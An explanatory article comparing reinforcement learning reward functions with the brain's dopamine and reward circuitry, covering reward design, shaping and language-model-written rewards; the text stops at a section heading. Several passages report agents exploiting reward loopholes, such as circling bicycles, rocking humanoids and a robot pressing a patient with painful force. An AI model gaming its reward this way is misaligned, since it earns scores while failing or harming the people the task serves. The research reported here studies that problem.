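# How the reward functions of artificial agents differ from the human reward system

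## What reward means in machine learning and in the brain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Engineers have used it to train programs that play backgammon, chess and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to shape the behaviour of language models. The idea came from the psychology of animal learning. Edward Thorndike, who watched cats solve puzzles, proposed the law of effect: animals repeat actions that lead to pleasant outcomes and drop actions that lead to unpleasant ones. Psychologists later described this kind of learning with equations, and computer scientists turned the equations into algorithms. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that the firing of cells in the monkey brain closely resembled one of those algorithms.

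The word "reward" means different things when we say that a program maximises reward and when we say that a person does. People choose the rule that produces a program's reward, whereas in a human being, circuits that evolved produce reward from the state of the body and what the senses pick up.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The learner in reinforcement learning is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward signal, a single number that may be zero most of the time. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into that number. In chess, the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward function can be as simple as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0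 for everything else. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

That means more reward over time, since a move that wins a pawn now may lose the game forty moves later. The usual quantity to maximise is the discounted return:

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it is one step away and about 0.35 if it is ten steps away.

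In the middle of a game the return is still unknown, because the rest of the game has not happened. Many agents therefore learn a value function, V, which estimates the return to expect from each state. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a way to improve such estimates in the 1980s, under the name of temporal difference learning. If the estimates are right, the value of the present state should equal, on average, the reward received now plus the discounted value of the next state. Any mismatch is a prediction error, δ (delta):

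δ = r(t) + γ V(t+1) − V(t)

The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction α (alpha) of the error, the learning rate:

new V(t) = old V(t) + α δ

Suppose an agent expects 0.5 from a state, receives a reward of 1 there, and nothing follows. V(t+1) is 0, so the prediction error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the same thing happens again, the error is 0.45 and the estimate rises to 0.595. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after twenty updates the estimate is about 0.94. The reward is still 1, but the prediction error has shrunk to about 0.06.

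### How language models enter the loop

Developers apply this loop to language models late in training. The first stage, pretraining, uses no reward. The model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to give the actual next piece a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text in the manner of the people who wrote the training data.

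In the reinforcement learning that follows, the state is the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and a grader scores the finished answer or task. The grader may be a person, a program that tests code the model wrote, or a reward model, which is a second neural network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The training algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

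So reward acts here on a system that can already write. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, started from random moves and learned only from the results of its games. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher with his own theory of how the brain steers its learning, argues that the abilities of language models come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, a process he considers unlike anything in biology. If he is right, reward functions explain less of what language models can do than of how well AlphaZero plays chess. Developers can change that proportion, since they decide how much training to do at each stage.

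### Five things people confuse

In ordinary speech, "reward" can mean the cake, the pleasure of eating it, or the reason for walking to the bakery. Researchers sometimes use the word just as loosely, and at least five things need separate names.

| | A chess program | A person who likes cake |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding object or event | Checkmate on the board | The cake |
| Reward signal | The number +1 | The brain activity that eating the cake sets off |
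| Value function | The estimate, from a given position, of reward still to come | The learned expectation that the sight of a bakery brings |
| Goal | What the play is aiming at, such as trapping a queen | Getting to the shop before it shuts |
| Fitness function | The designer's measure of the finished program, such as its results against rivals | Reproductive success |

A reward signal can change even when the rewarding object stays the same. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, trained monkeys to bid for fruit juice under rules that made it best to bid what the juice was worth to them. The animals' bids for identical amounts of juice varied from trial to trial, and the responses of certain dopamine neurons rose and fell with the bids. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated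 Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that what computer scientists call rewards would be better named reward signals, because the mathematics uses only the number, regardless of what caused it.

Singh and colleagues match the reward of an artificial agent to primary reward in animals, which works without any learning, as food does for a hungry animal. A value function, by contrast, is learned, and corresponds to what psychologists call secondary reward. A banknote, for example, is not rewarding to a newborn, but becomes rewarding as a person learns that it predicts other rewards.

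Goals are a further step away. Genes don't specify the goal of getting out of debt, for example. A person acquires it through a long interaction between innate rewards and learned knowledge of the world. Similarly, an artificial agent's reward function shapes which goals it acquires, but those goals are distinct from the reward function, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that they match it.

The fitness function, finally, scores a whole lifetime of behaviour. A designer or evolution can use it to choose between reward functions by comparing how well the resulting learners do. It is of no use for learning within one life because, as an essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk explains, a signal for failing to survive would reach the animal when it was already dead. Evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth and play.

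### Where an animal's reward signals arise

The standard textbook diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent sending actions to an environment, which sends back states and rewards. This is harmless for a chess program, but Singh and colleagues call it seriously misleading as a picture of an animal, because it suggests that reward signals come from things in the outside world, such as a cake.

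Their redrawn diagram splits the environment in two. The external environment is the world as usually understood. The internal environment consists of the animal's own body and the parts of its brain outside the agent, which is now only the part that learns and decides. The agent's outputs are called "decisions" instead of "actions" because the muscles that carry them out also belong to the internal environment. The internal environment also includes the "critic", which produces reward signals, so all of an animal's reward signals arise inside its body but outside the agent.

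Reward signals depend on information from both inside and outside the animal. How rewarding food is depends on how full the animal is. The psychologist Harry Harlow observed rhesus monkeys working at mechanical puzzles for hours with no prize for solving them. The monkeys were responding at least in part to properties of the puzzles.

The redrawing leaves the equations unchanged, but it changes what it means to reward a person. An employer can give money and a parent can give praise, but these are only inputs to the person's internal critic, which determines the reward signal. The exceptions are drugs or electrodes that physically bypass the critic.

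### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain send to many other regions. By the 1990s several lines of evidence tied it to reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects. Rats press bars to stimulate dopamine pathways through an implanted electrode, and often prefer this to food or sex. Animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. Recordings from single neurons contradict the popular view, encouraged by this evidence, that dopamine is the brain's reward.

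*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) draws on recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the monkey received its reward. After several days, they fired the burst when the light came on instead of after the reward. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no reward, the neurons' firing rate dropped well below its resting level exactly when the reward should have come.

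The formula for δ gives the same three results. In a simple example, the light and a juice reward of 1 are two successive moments, γ is 1, and all values start at 0. On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1. Repeated trials raise the value of the juice moment, and then the value of the light moment before it, until both are 1. From then on, the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. Because the monkey cannot predict when the light will come, the value just before it is still 0, and the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice does not come, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1.

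Dopamine is closer to a prediction error than to reward. A trained monkey still gets its juice and still works for it, but the burst of dopamine activity now follows the cue that predicts the juice instead of the juice itself. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, dopamine neurons receive a measure of reward, r(t), as one of their inputs and combine it with the change in what the brain predicts, so the reward signal has to come from somewhere upstream of them.

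The idea also explained an older puzzle, which psychologists call blocking. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe a 2013 test of this explanation. When Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons during this kind of training, the rats did learn about the added cue. This experiment is stronger evidence than any recording of dopamine neurons, because it shows that the signal can cause learning rather than merely accompany it.

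Evidence from healthy people took much longer, because researchers don't implant electrodes in healthy human brains for this purpose. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, instead measured rapid changes in dopamine inside the nose while volunteers learned to expect drinks or money. In both tasks, the dopamine peaks moved from the reward back to the cue that predicted it. In the money task, the pattern readjusted quickly when the experimenters changed the size or timing of the payment without warning.

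### What later experiments dispute

Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect the field to either heavily revise the theory or abandon it. Even in the original recordings, only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed these responses.

Some other dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting things other than reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right according to the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum followed the animals' movements. The signal shrank as each movement became a predictable response to its sound, and it did not depend on whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers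 stimulated dopamine release there, the mice became more likely to repeat the choice they had just made. A signal like this teaches habits regardless of whether they lead to reward.

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented rats with pairs of neutral cues, A then B, without any reward. Dopamine responses to B faded faster than responses to A, as expected if B was no longer surprising. When the researchers reversed the order, the response to B returned immediately. This happened even in the nucleus accumbens, the region where the classic reward pattern is clearest.

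These two results extend the theory but keep its core, since the signals are still prediction errors. A third result challenges that core. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a brief tone meant sugar water. One group had about a minute between a reward and the next tone, and the other had ten minutes. Mice in the one-minute group learned after about 94 pairings and mice in the ten-minute group after about 9, which took the same total time, so the extra pairings added nothing. On the standard account, each pairing is a chance to learn, and the one-minute group should have been far ahead after an hour.

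Making the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards could rescue the temporal difference formula, but nothing in the theory justifies that rule. Burke and colleagues prefer a mechanism in which a reward triggers a backward search for the cues that came before it. Qian and colleagues weakened a learned cue by giving animals extra rewards, and found that extra rewards without a cue weakened it more than extra rewards that followed another cue. They took this as evidence that the brain predicts forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the backward-looking account by replying that two cues for the same reward may come to share a representation, which would protect the first cue, and the dispute remains unresolved.

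Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that bursts of dopamine help to drive an animal's learned response directly, as well as changing what the animal has learned.

None of these rival theories revives the idea that dopamine is reward itself, but they do challenge a simple equation between brains and programs. The basic artificial agent described above learns from one kind of error about one number, while a rodent brain seems to send out several teaching signals at once, some unrelated to reward.

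### A learning part and a steering part

If dopamine neurons receive their measure of reward from elsewhere, something must produce it, and Byrnes offers a theory of what does. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, more than nine tenths of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It begins with almost no useful content and builds a model of the world through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired by the genes. It runs innate reactions, sends reward signals to the learning subsystem, and contains the critic from the redrawn diagram. Byrnes holds that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem.

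The best recent evidence for the division between learning and steering regions comes from counting cell types. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) point out that in atlases of the mouse brain, the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. They infer that learning regions grow by making more copies of the same few components, while steering regions grow by adding specialised ones. In rodents, stimulating specific cell groups in the steering regions can produce thirst, itch, nausea or the effects of social isolation. Chen and Macosko identify the steering subsystem with the organism's reward function and compare it to the line of AlphaZero's code that returns +1 for a win.

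The cell counts are consistent with that interpretation but do not establish it. A region full of specialised reflexes would look just as varied. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's examples, needs elaborate circuitry but produces no reward. The stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence about reward.

The theory also has to explain why people feel ashamed in front of colleagues and worry about debts, since a hardwired circuit cannot contain the concept of a colleague or a debt. Byrnes proposes that certain circuits in the learning part, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict the steering part's upcoming reactions, such as goosebumps or tears. They find which learned concepts help with the prediction, and this connects those concepts to innate reactions. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but describes it as far from validated in its details. Byrnes says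 that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker are likely to reject his starting point, because they believe that the cortex has a good deal of specialised structure built in.

### Whether the brain has a reward function

Some researchers think "reward function" is the wrong description of a brain. They object partly that the phrase makes reward sound like something out in the world, which the diagram of Singh and colleagues addresses. Their other objection is harder to answer: the phrase implies that the brain maximises a discounted sum of one quantity. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, write as biologists who use reinforcement learning but find many of its assumptions implausible. Animals trade speed against accuracy and cooperation against competition. Such conflicts usually have a range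 of equally good compromises, and individuals differ, often for life, in which one they settle on. A model that looks for the single best policy treats those differences as noise.

Another school of thought describes the brain as a set of feedback loops rather than a reward maximiser, with each loop working somewhat like a thermostat. In *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback*, Byrnes responds to one such theory and finds common ground with it on innate drives, such as the badness of pain.

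Byrnes's reply to the wider objection is partly about terminology. Psychologists were talking about reinforcement long before computer scientists were, and AI researchers would readily classify an algorithm that worked the way the brain does as reinforcement learning. His more substantial argument is about where motives come from. If the reward function of MuZero, another of DeepMind's game-playing programs, always returned 0, he writes, the program would produce random outputs forever; "it won't start fighting for justice". A cortex that only learned to predict its sensory inputs would likewise form a detailed picture of the world but have no reason to prefer one state of it to another.

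This argument works well against the idea that people reason their way to their deepest motives from nothing. It is much weaker against Govoni and colleagues, because many separate evaluators with no common total could also supply motives. Byrnes concedes that talk of a reward function in the brain oversimplifies a little. The phrase is defensible if it refers only to the mostly innate circuits that turn events in the body and the world into reward signals. It is an open question whether those signals ever add up to one number in people, and whether anything in the brain maximises it. The designers of a chess program, by contrast, define the number themselves and then choose an algorithm to increase it.

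## How engineers write and change an agent's reward function

Byrnes considers a program that learns a board game from rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If someone swaps the two numbers in its code, the same learning algorithm and amount of training make the program better and better at losing. A program that would have become superhuman at winning Othello would instead become superhuman at losing it.

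Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and that the rest is about how to maximise it. Most engineers work out the reward by trial and error, with mixed results.

### Edits that matter and edits that do not

Swapping the signs multiplies every reward by −1. Multiplying every reward by a positive number instead leaves the best policy unchanged. If an engineer multiplies by 10, for example, every return becomes ten times larger, so a policy that used to beat another by 3 now beats it by 30. The size of the rewards can still affect training, because neural networks often learn badly from very large or very small numbers.

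Adding a constant to every reward is riskier. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to each reward raises every return by 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 when γ is 0.9, so all policies gain equally. But most tasks end, and in those the constant can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot in a maze receives −1 at every step until it finds the exit, so its best policy is to take the shortest way out. If the engineer adds 2 to each reward, the robot receives +1 at every step instead, and its best policy is to stay in the maze forever.

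### The design loop

The rules of chess define a win, and a program can easily check for one. An engineer who wants a robot to cross a room can write an equally simple reward, 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. But a robot that starts with random movements may never arrive, and then it has nothing to learn from. Engineers usually replace such a sparse reward with a dense one, which gives the agent some feedback at almost every step.

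They do this in a loop. *CycleRL* (2026), which describes a controller for a self-riding bicycle, shows how it begins. The engineer chooses which features of the behaviour to reward. For the bicycle these include staying upright, keeping to a target speed and pointing in the right direction, and there is a penalty for jerky control. The engineer then sets weights, which determine how much each feature counts, and the program adds everything up. In simplified form:

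r = w₁ × (still upright) + w₂ × (speed near target) + w₃ × (heading near target) − w₄ × (jerkiness)

The first term is a constant reward per step, like the one that kept the robot in the maze. Here it is useful because the reward stops if the bicycle falls over.

Next, the engineer trains a policy on this reward and watches what it does. If the bicycle holds its speed but drifts off course, heading may need more weight in the reward. The engineer changes the numbers, then trains and checks the policy again.

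The standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, advises designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve and let the agent discover how. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that one of the textbook's own examples departs from this advice by giving the agent a bonus for exploration. They also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function within the past year. Fifteen had started at least partly from someone else's reward function, and 22 had refined theirs by trial and error. After training, 13 had changed the reward because the agent's performance had stalled, and seven because the agent was exploiting a loophole. An earlier audit of rewards for self-driving cars found that every publication it covered had also used trial and error.

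### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward function refined through many rounds of this loop works well with the algorithm the engineer was using. Booth and colleagues tested whether it would also work with a different algorithm. Their task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent lives for 200 steps. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and a meal prevents hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

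A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. The researchers discarded the reward functions that would obviously keep the agent at the water and tested the other 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns how much return to expect from each action in each state. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm, trained new agents, and compared how the reward functions ranked before and after the change. They measured the similarity of the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

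How well a reward function worked under one setting barely predicted how well it would work under another. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed from 0.25 to 0.05. For example, one function gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other situation. Over the whole of training, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent an average of between 87,000 and 102,000 steps fed, compared with between 5,000 and 20,000 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99.

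Varying the discount factor is debatable because it is part of what the agent maximises, so changing it can alter the best policy as well as the learning. Changing the learning rate doesn't alter the best policy, but the ranking was hardly more stable under that change.

Switching algorithms had similar effects. The researchers compared four algorithms in pairs, using 107 handwritten reward functions. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, although 107 functions are too few to estimate most of these values precisely. In the most extreme case, agents spent about 232,000 steps fed under one algorithm and 107 under another. Part of that gap was luck, but the averages over 30 new runs still differed greatly, at roughly 139,000 and 15,000 steps.

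A researcher who tunes a reward function using their own algorithm, then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward, unintentionally gives their own an advantage. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once, as an adjustable setting, to help a particular algorithm learn.

The researchers then gave thirty participants, mostly PhD students but also seven advanced undergraduates, an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. Every available algorithm could learn from a simple reward function that gave 1 when the agent was fed and 0 when it was hungry, but 97 per cent of the participants wrote a more complex one.

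When the food and water were in adjacent corners, the best policy under 25 of the 30 final reward functions was also the best way to do the task. When they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 14, so 16 participants (53 per cent) had written a faulty reward function. Booth and colleagues also examined the 22 participants who had tried several functions and ended with one that was correct in at least the adjacent layout. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had abandoned a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose definition of overfitting, since a final choice could do best with two of the algorithms and still count as overfitted because of the third.

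The recordings of participants thinking aloud better explain why the rewards went wrong. Most participants rated each situation by how good it seemed. One gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. This ranking seems reasonable, but a reinforcement learning agent adds up its rewards over time. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it collects about 0.3 at every step. If it leaves to find food, it may become thirsty during a walk of up to nine steps, and it then loses 1 at every hungry step until it gets back to the water. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

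Eighty-three per cent of the participants reasoned this way at some point, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem. Engineers on real projects have far longer than an hour, but they also have more weights to set and often have no true measure of success to check the result against.

### Bonuses on the way to a goal

Engineers add bonuses, called shaping rewards, to speed up learning. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in the 1930s guided animals towards complicated behaviour through simpler steps.

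Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal, with a bonus for getting closer. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent rode in small circles and never reached the goal. It earned a bonus on the half of each circle that brought it closer and received no penalty on the half that took it away, so it could keep collecting bonuses indefinitely. A football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball similarly learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

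An obvious repair is to charge the bicycle for moving away as much as it earned for moving closer. This is nearly right. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact rule. The engineer gives every state a number called its potential, Φ (phi), which can be any rough guess at how promising the state is. For the bicycle it could be minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that a bicycle 100 metres away has a potential of −100. The bonus for each step is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

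F(t) = γ Φ(t+1) − Φ(t)

To see what the bonuses add to the return, discount them in the usual way and write out the sum:

F(0) + γ F(1) + γ² F(2) + … = [γ Φ(1) − Φ(0)] + [γ² Φ(2) − γ Φ(1)] + [γ³ Φ(3) − γ² Φ(2)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so the sum folds up like a telescope. After n steps, all that remains is γⁿ Φ(n) − Φ(0). If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some limit, γⁿ Φ(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. In a task that ends, the engineer gets the same result by setting the potential of the final state to zero. Either way:

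new return = old return − Φ(0)

Φ(0) is the potential of the agent's starting state, which its later actions cannot change. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, 100 for the bicycle, so the best policy stays the best.

Without the γ in the rule, the bicycle could still gain reward by circling. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal, moves 20 metres closer in one step and moves 20 metres back in the next. If the bonus is just the change in distance, the bicycle earns 20 and then loses 20, but the loss comes a step later and counts as only 18. That leaves a net gain of 2, which the bicycle can repeat. Under the rule of Ng and colleagues, the first step earns 0.9 × (−80) + 100 = 28 and the second earns 0.9 × (−100) + 80 = −10, which counts as −9, for a total of 19. Standing still for two steps earns 10 and then another 10, which counts as 9, so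 the total is also 19 and riding back and forth has no advantage.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy in some environment, so an engineer who doesn't know more about the environment has to use this form to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The course notes credit the operations researcher Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the theorem to describe all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

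The theorem doesn't provide a good potential, so engineers have to choose one. The ideal choice would be the true value function, which gives the total future reward the agent can expect from each state, but an engineer who already had it would have little reason to train an agent. A poor choice doesn't change the best policy, but it can make the agent slower to find it. Shaping also leaves any mistakes in the original reward in place, so if the best policy under that reward was to drink forever, it remains the best policy after shaping.

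### Reward code written by language models

A language model can write the reward function and revise it after each round of training. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, reproduces Eureka and 13 other methods in a common framework and describes one run in detail.

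In that run, a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model receives a description of the task and information about the simulated environment, but not the reward function that comes with it. It writes eight reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a separate policy on each for a million steps and measures how often it presses the button. The policy trained on the best reward function succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the worst never did. Eureka keeps the best reward function, gives the model a record of how each component of the reward changed during training, and prompts it for improved versions. The spread in results suggests that the model's individual attempts are unreliable, and that much of the method's strength comes from trying several and measuring the results.

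Later systems add search trees, evolving populations of reward functions, or a second model that judges success from images. Most of these additions seem to help little. In a comparison of six methods with equal amounts of training, REvolve was generally strongest and the others were hard to tell apart. The same researchers tested 30 individual design choices, including several of their own, and found that only four clearly helped. One of the four was to keep the version of the policy that had earned the most reward during training. By adding five simple choices to an existing method, the researchers produced two new methods that ranked first and second across 21 tasks.

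They attribute the limited gains from further rounds to the language model mainly adjusting weights, since most of the reward functions are weighted sums. Human designers also spend much of their time adjusting such weights.

A more serious problem was that policies could score well while behaving badly. Two of the researchers watched the trained policies and rated how well and how naturally each did its task. Their ratings of success correlated strongly with the benchmark scores on simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but weakly for simulated humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than three quarters of the available benchmark reward, and the raters considered all nine unnatural. Some walking and crawling policies flailed frantically. The researchers then wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made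 it rock in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Two raters from the research team are a small sample, but they are enough to establish that rocking in place isn't walking. These methods search for a reward function that leads to a high score, so they are only as good as the measure used for scoring. Automation therefore moves the difficulty from writing the reward function to writing that measure. Here, the measures left out most of what people mean by walking or by helping a patient.

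### Checking a reward against people's preferences

All of these methods have to train a policy to find out whether a reward is any good. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, study a check that needs no training. A person watches pairs of recorded attempts at the task and picks the better one in each pair. The engineer then uses the reward function to calculate a return for each attempt. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the returns agree with the person's choices:

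coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only on returns, and Y is the number that only the person considers tied. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q) / (P + Q). If a reward function agrees with the person on 12 pairs and disagrees on 3, the coefficient is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

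To find out whether this helps, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. One of the researchers had recorded preferences between pairs of landings, and the participants had to find weights that matched these preferences. All of them could see the return their weights gave each landing, and six also saw the coefficient, which changed as they adjusted the weights.

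Agents trained on the final weights of the six participants with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, against 20 per cent for the five participants without it. The difference was barely statistically significant, and with so few participants the true effect could be much smaller. Both groups had to work hard, changing the weights 44 and 50 times on average. Agents trained on the game's built-in reward function land successfully every time.

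Muslimani and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to adjust the weights. An algorithm can learn little from the number of agreements, because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the count. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth curve that rises as the preferred attempt's return increases relative to the other's. The curve flattens at both ends, so a pair has little influence on the weights if the reward function gives the rejected attempt a much higher return.

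In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers labelled the faster of two laps as the better one and used each method to find the weight for progress along the track. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0. The usual method, in which wrongly ranked pairs keep a strong influence on the result, gave 0.5, and the existing reward used 1.0. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC weight averaged 270.7 seconds for their fastest lap, about five seconds quicker than agents trained with the existing reward and seven quicker than those trained with the usual method's weight.

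Preferences can also help when even collecting example behaviour would be dangerous or expensive, as with insulin doses for a patient. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) let two language models discuss a task, one as the person who wants it done and the other as a facilitator. The models agree on a short list of features and write code to measure them. A program then makes up pairs of outcomes, such as fewer critical cases of a disease under a strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. A person or a language model picks the better outcome in each pair, and an algorithm fits each feature's weight to these choices.

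The researchers compared the new method with asking a language model to write the reward function directly. They used the trajectory alignment coefficient to measure how well each result matched a known reward. For an insulin reward that put the patient's health first, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description of the aims and 0.27 with a realistic description, of the kind a careful person might write. It scored 0.21 with a much more detailed description, which another model had based on the code of the known reward. The new method scored 0.85 with the realistic description and 0.84 with the detailed one. Apparently the model could not get the weights right in a single attempt even from a very precise description, though the same description could guide a long series of choices between two outcomes.

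Direct prompting did well when the aim was simple. For a fleet of self-driving cars that only had to maximise average speed, it scored 0.94 or better with either description. When the cars also had to keep a safe distance, neither approach did well, and with the realistic description the new method did worse than direct prompting. Each result averages only three runs, and a language model made all the choices between outcomes in this part of the study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the finished rewards, so their scores measure agreement between two reward functions rather than how an agent would behave.

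### From the reward to the behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* defines the engineer's goal as finding the reward function R that gives the highest expected value of F(A(R)). A is the learning procedure, which turns a reward function into a policy, and F is the fitness function, which scores that policy. The engineer can write R and choose A and F, but training produces the policy. In most modern agents, the policy consists of the connection weights of a neural network, which are found by an optimisation algorithm rather than designed by anyone (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

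A trained policy therefore has no line of code where an engineer could swap the rewards, as they could swap the +1 and −1 in the board game. Editing the reward function affects a trained agent only if the engineer trains it further. Even then, the agent may learn a goal that matches the new reward in training but not in other situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

An agent's behaviour sometimes doesn't follow its reward, even in situations it trained on. Muslimani and colleagues also used Soft-TAC to produce an aggressive racing driver. The algorithm raised the reward for overtaking from 0.5 to 2.7 and cut the penalty for collisions from 0.5 to almost nothing. The resulting agents hit other cars and left the track more often than agents with the original reward, but they did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish in significantly better positions. In the researchers'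 view, the agents lost the time they might have gained because heavy contact can spin a car round and the ground beside the track slows it down.

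## How evolution set human rewards, and what can change them

In Singh and colleagues' account, evolution sets an animal's reward function, much as an engineer sets an artificial agent's. Evolution does this without training any individual animal. A reward function spreads when the animals that have it learn, over their lifetimes, to behave in ways that leave more offspring.

### One search inside another

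Their optimal reward framework consists of two searches. The inner search is a single life, in which an agent learns how to get reward in the environment where it happens to live. The outer search compares reward functions. It gives a candidate to an agent, lets the agent live out its life in a randomly drawn environment, and scores that life with the fitness function. It repeats this in many environments, averages the scores, and keeps the candidate with the highest average:

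r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

In this formula, r is a candidate reward function and h is the history of an agent's whole life as it learns from r. F(h) is the fitness score of that life, and E is the average over environments and over chance events within each. Suppose agents with one reward function score 12, 0 and 0 in three environments, and agents with another score 5 in all three. The averages are 4 and 5, so the second reward function is better.

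The winner therefore reflects what stays the same from one environment to the next, such as food being nourishing. Each agent has to learn for itself what changes, such as where the food is.

One candidate rewards fitness directly, for example by giving 1 for each child born and 0 for everything else. The winner can't do worse than this candidate, because the search includes it. Singh and colleagues' experiments show that the winner can do far better.

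### Why opening boxes became rewarding

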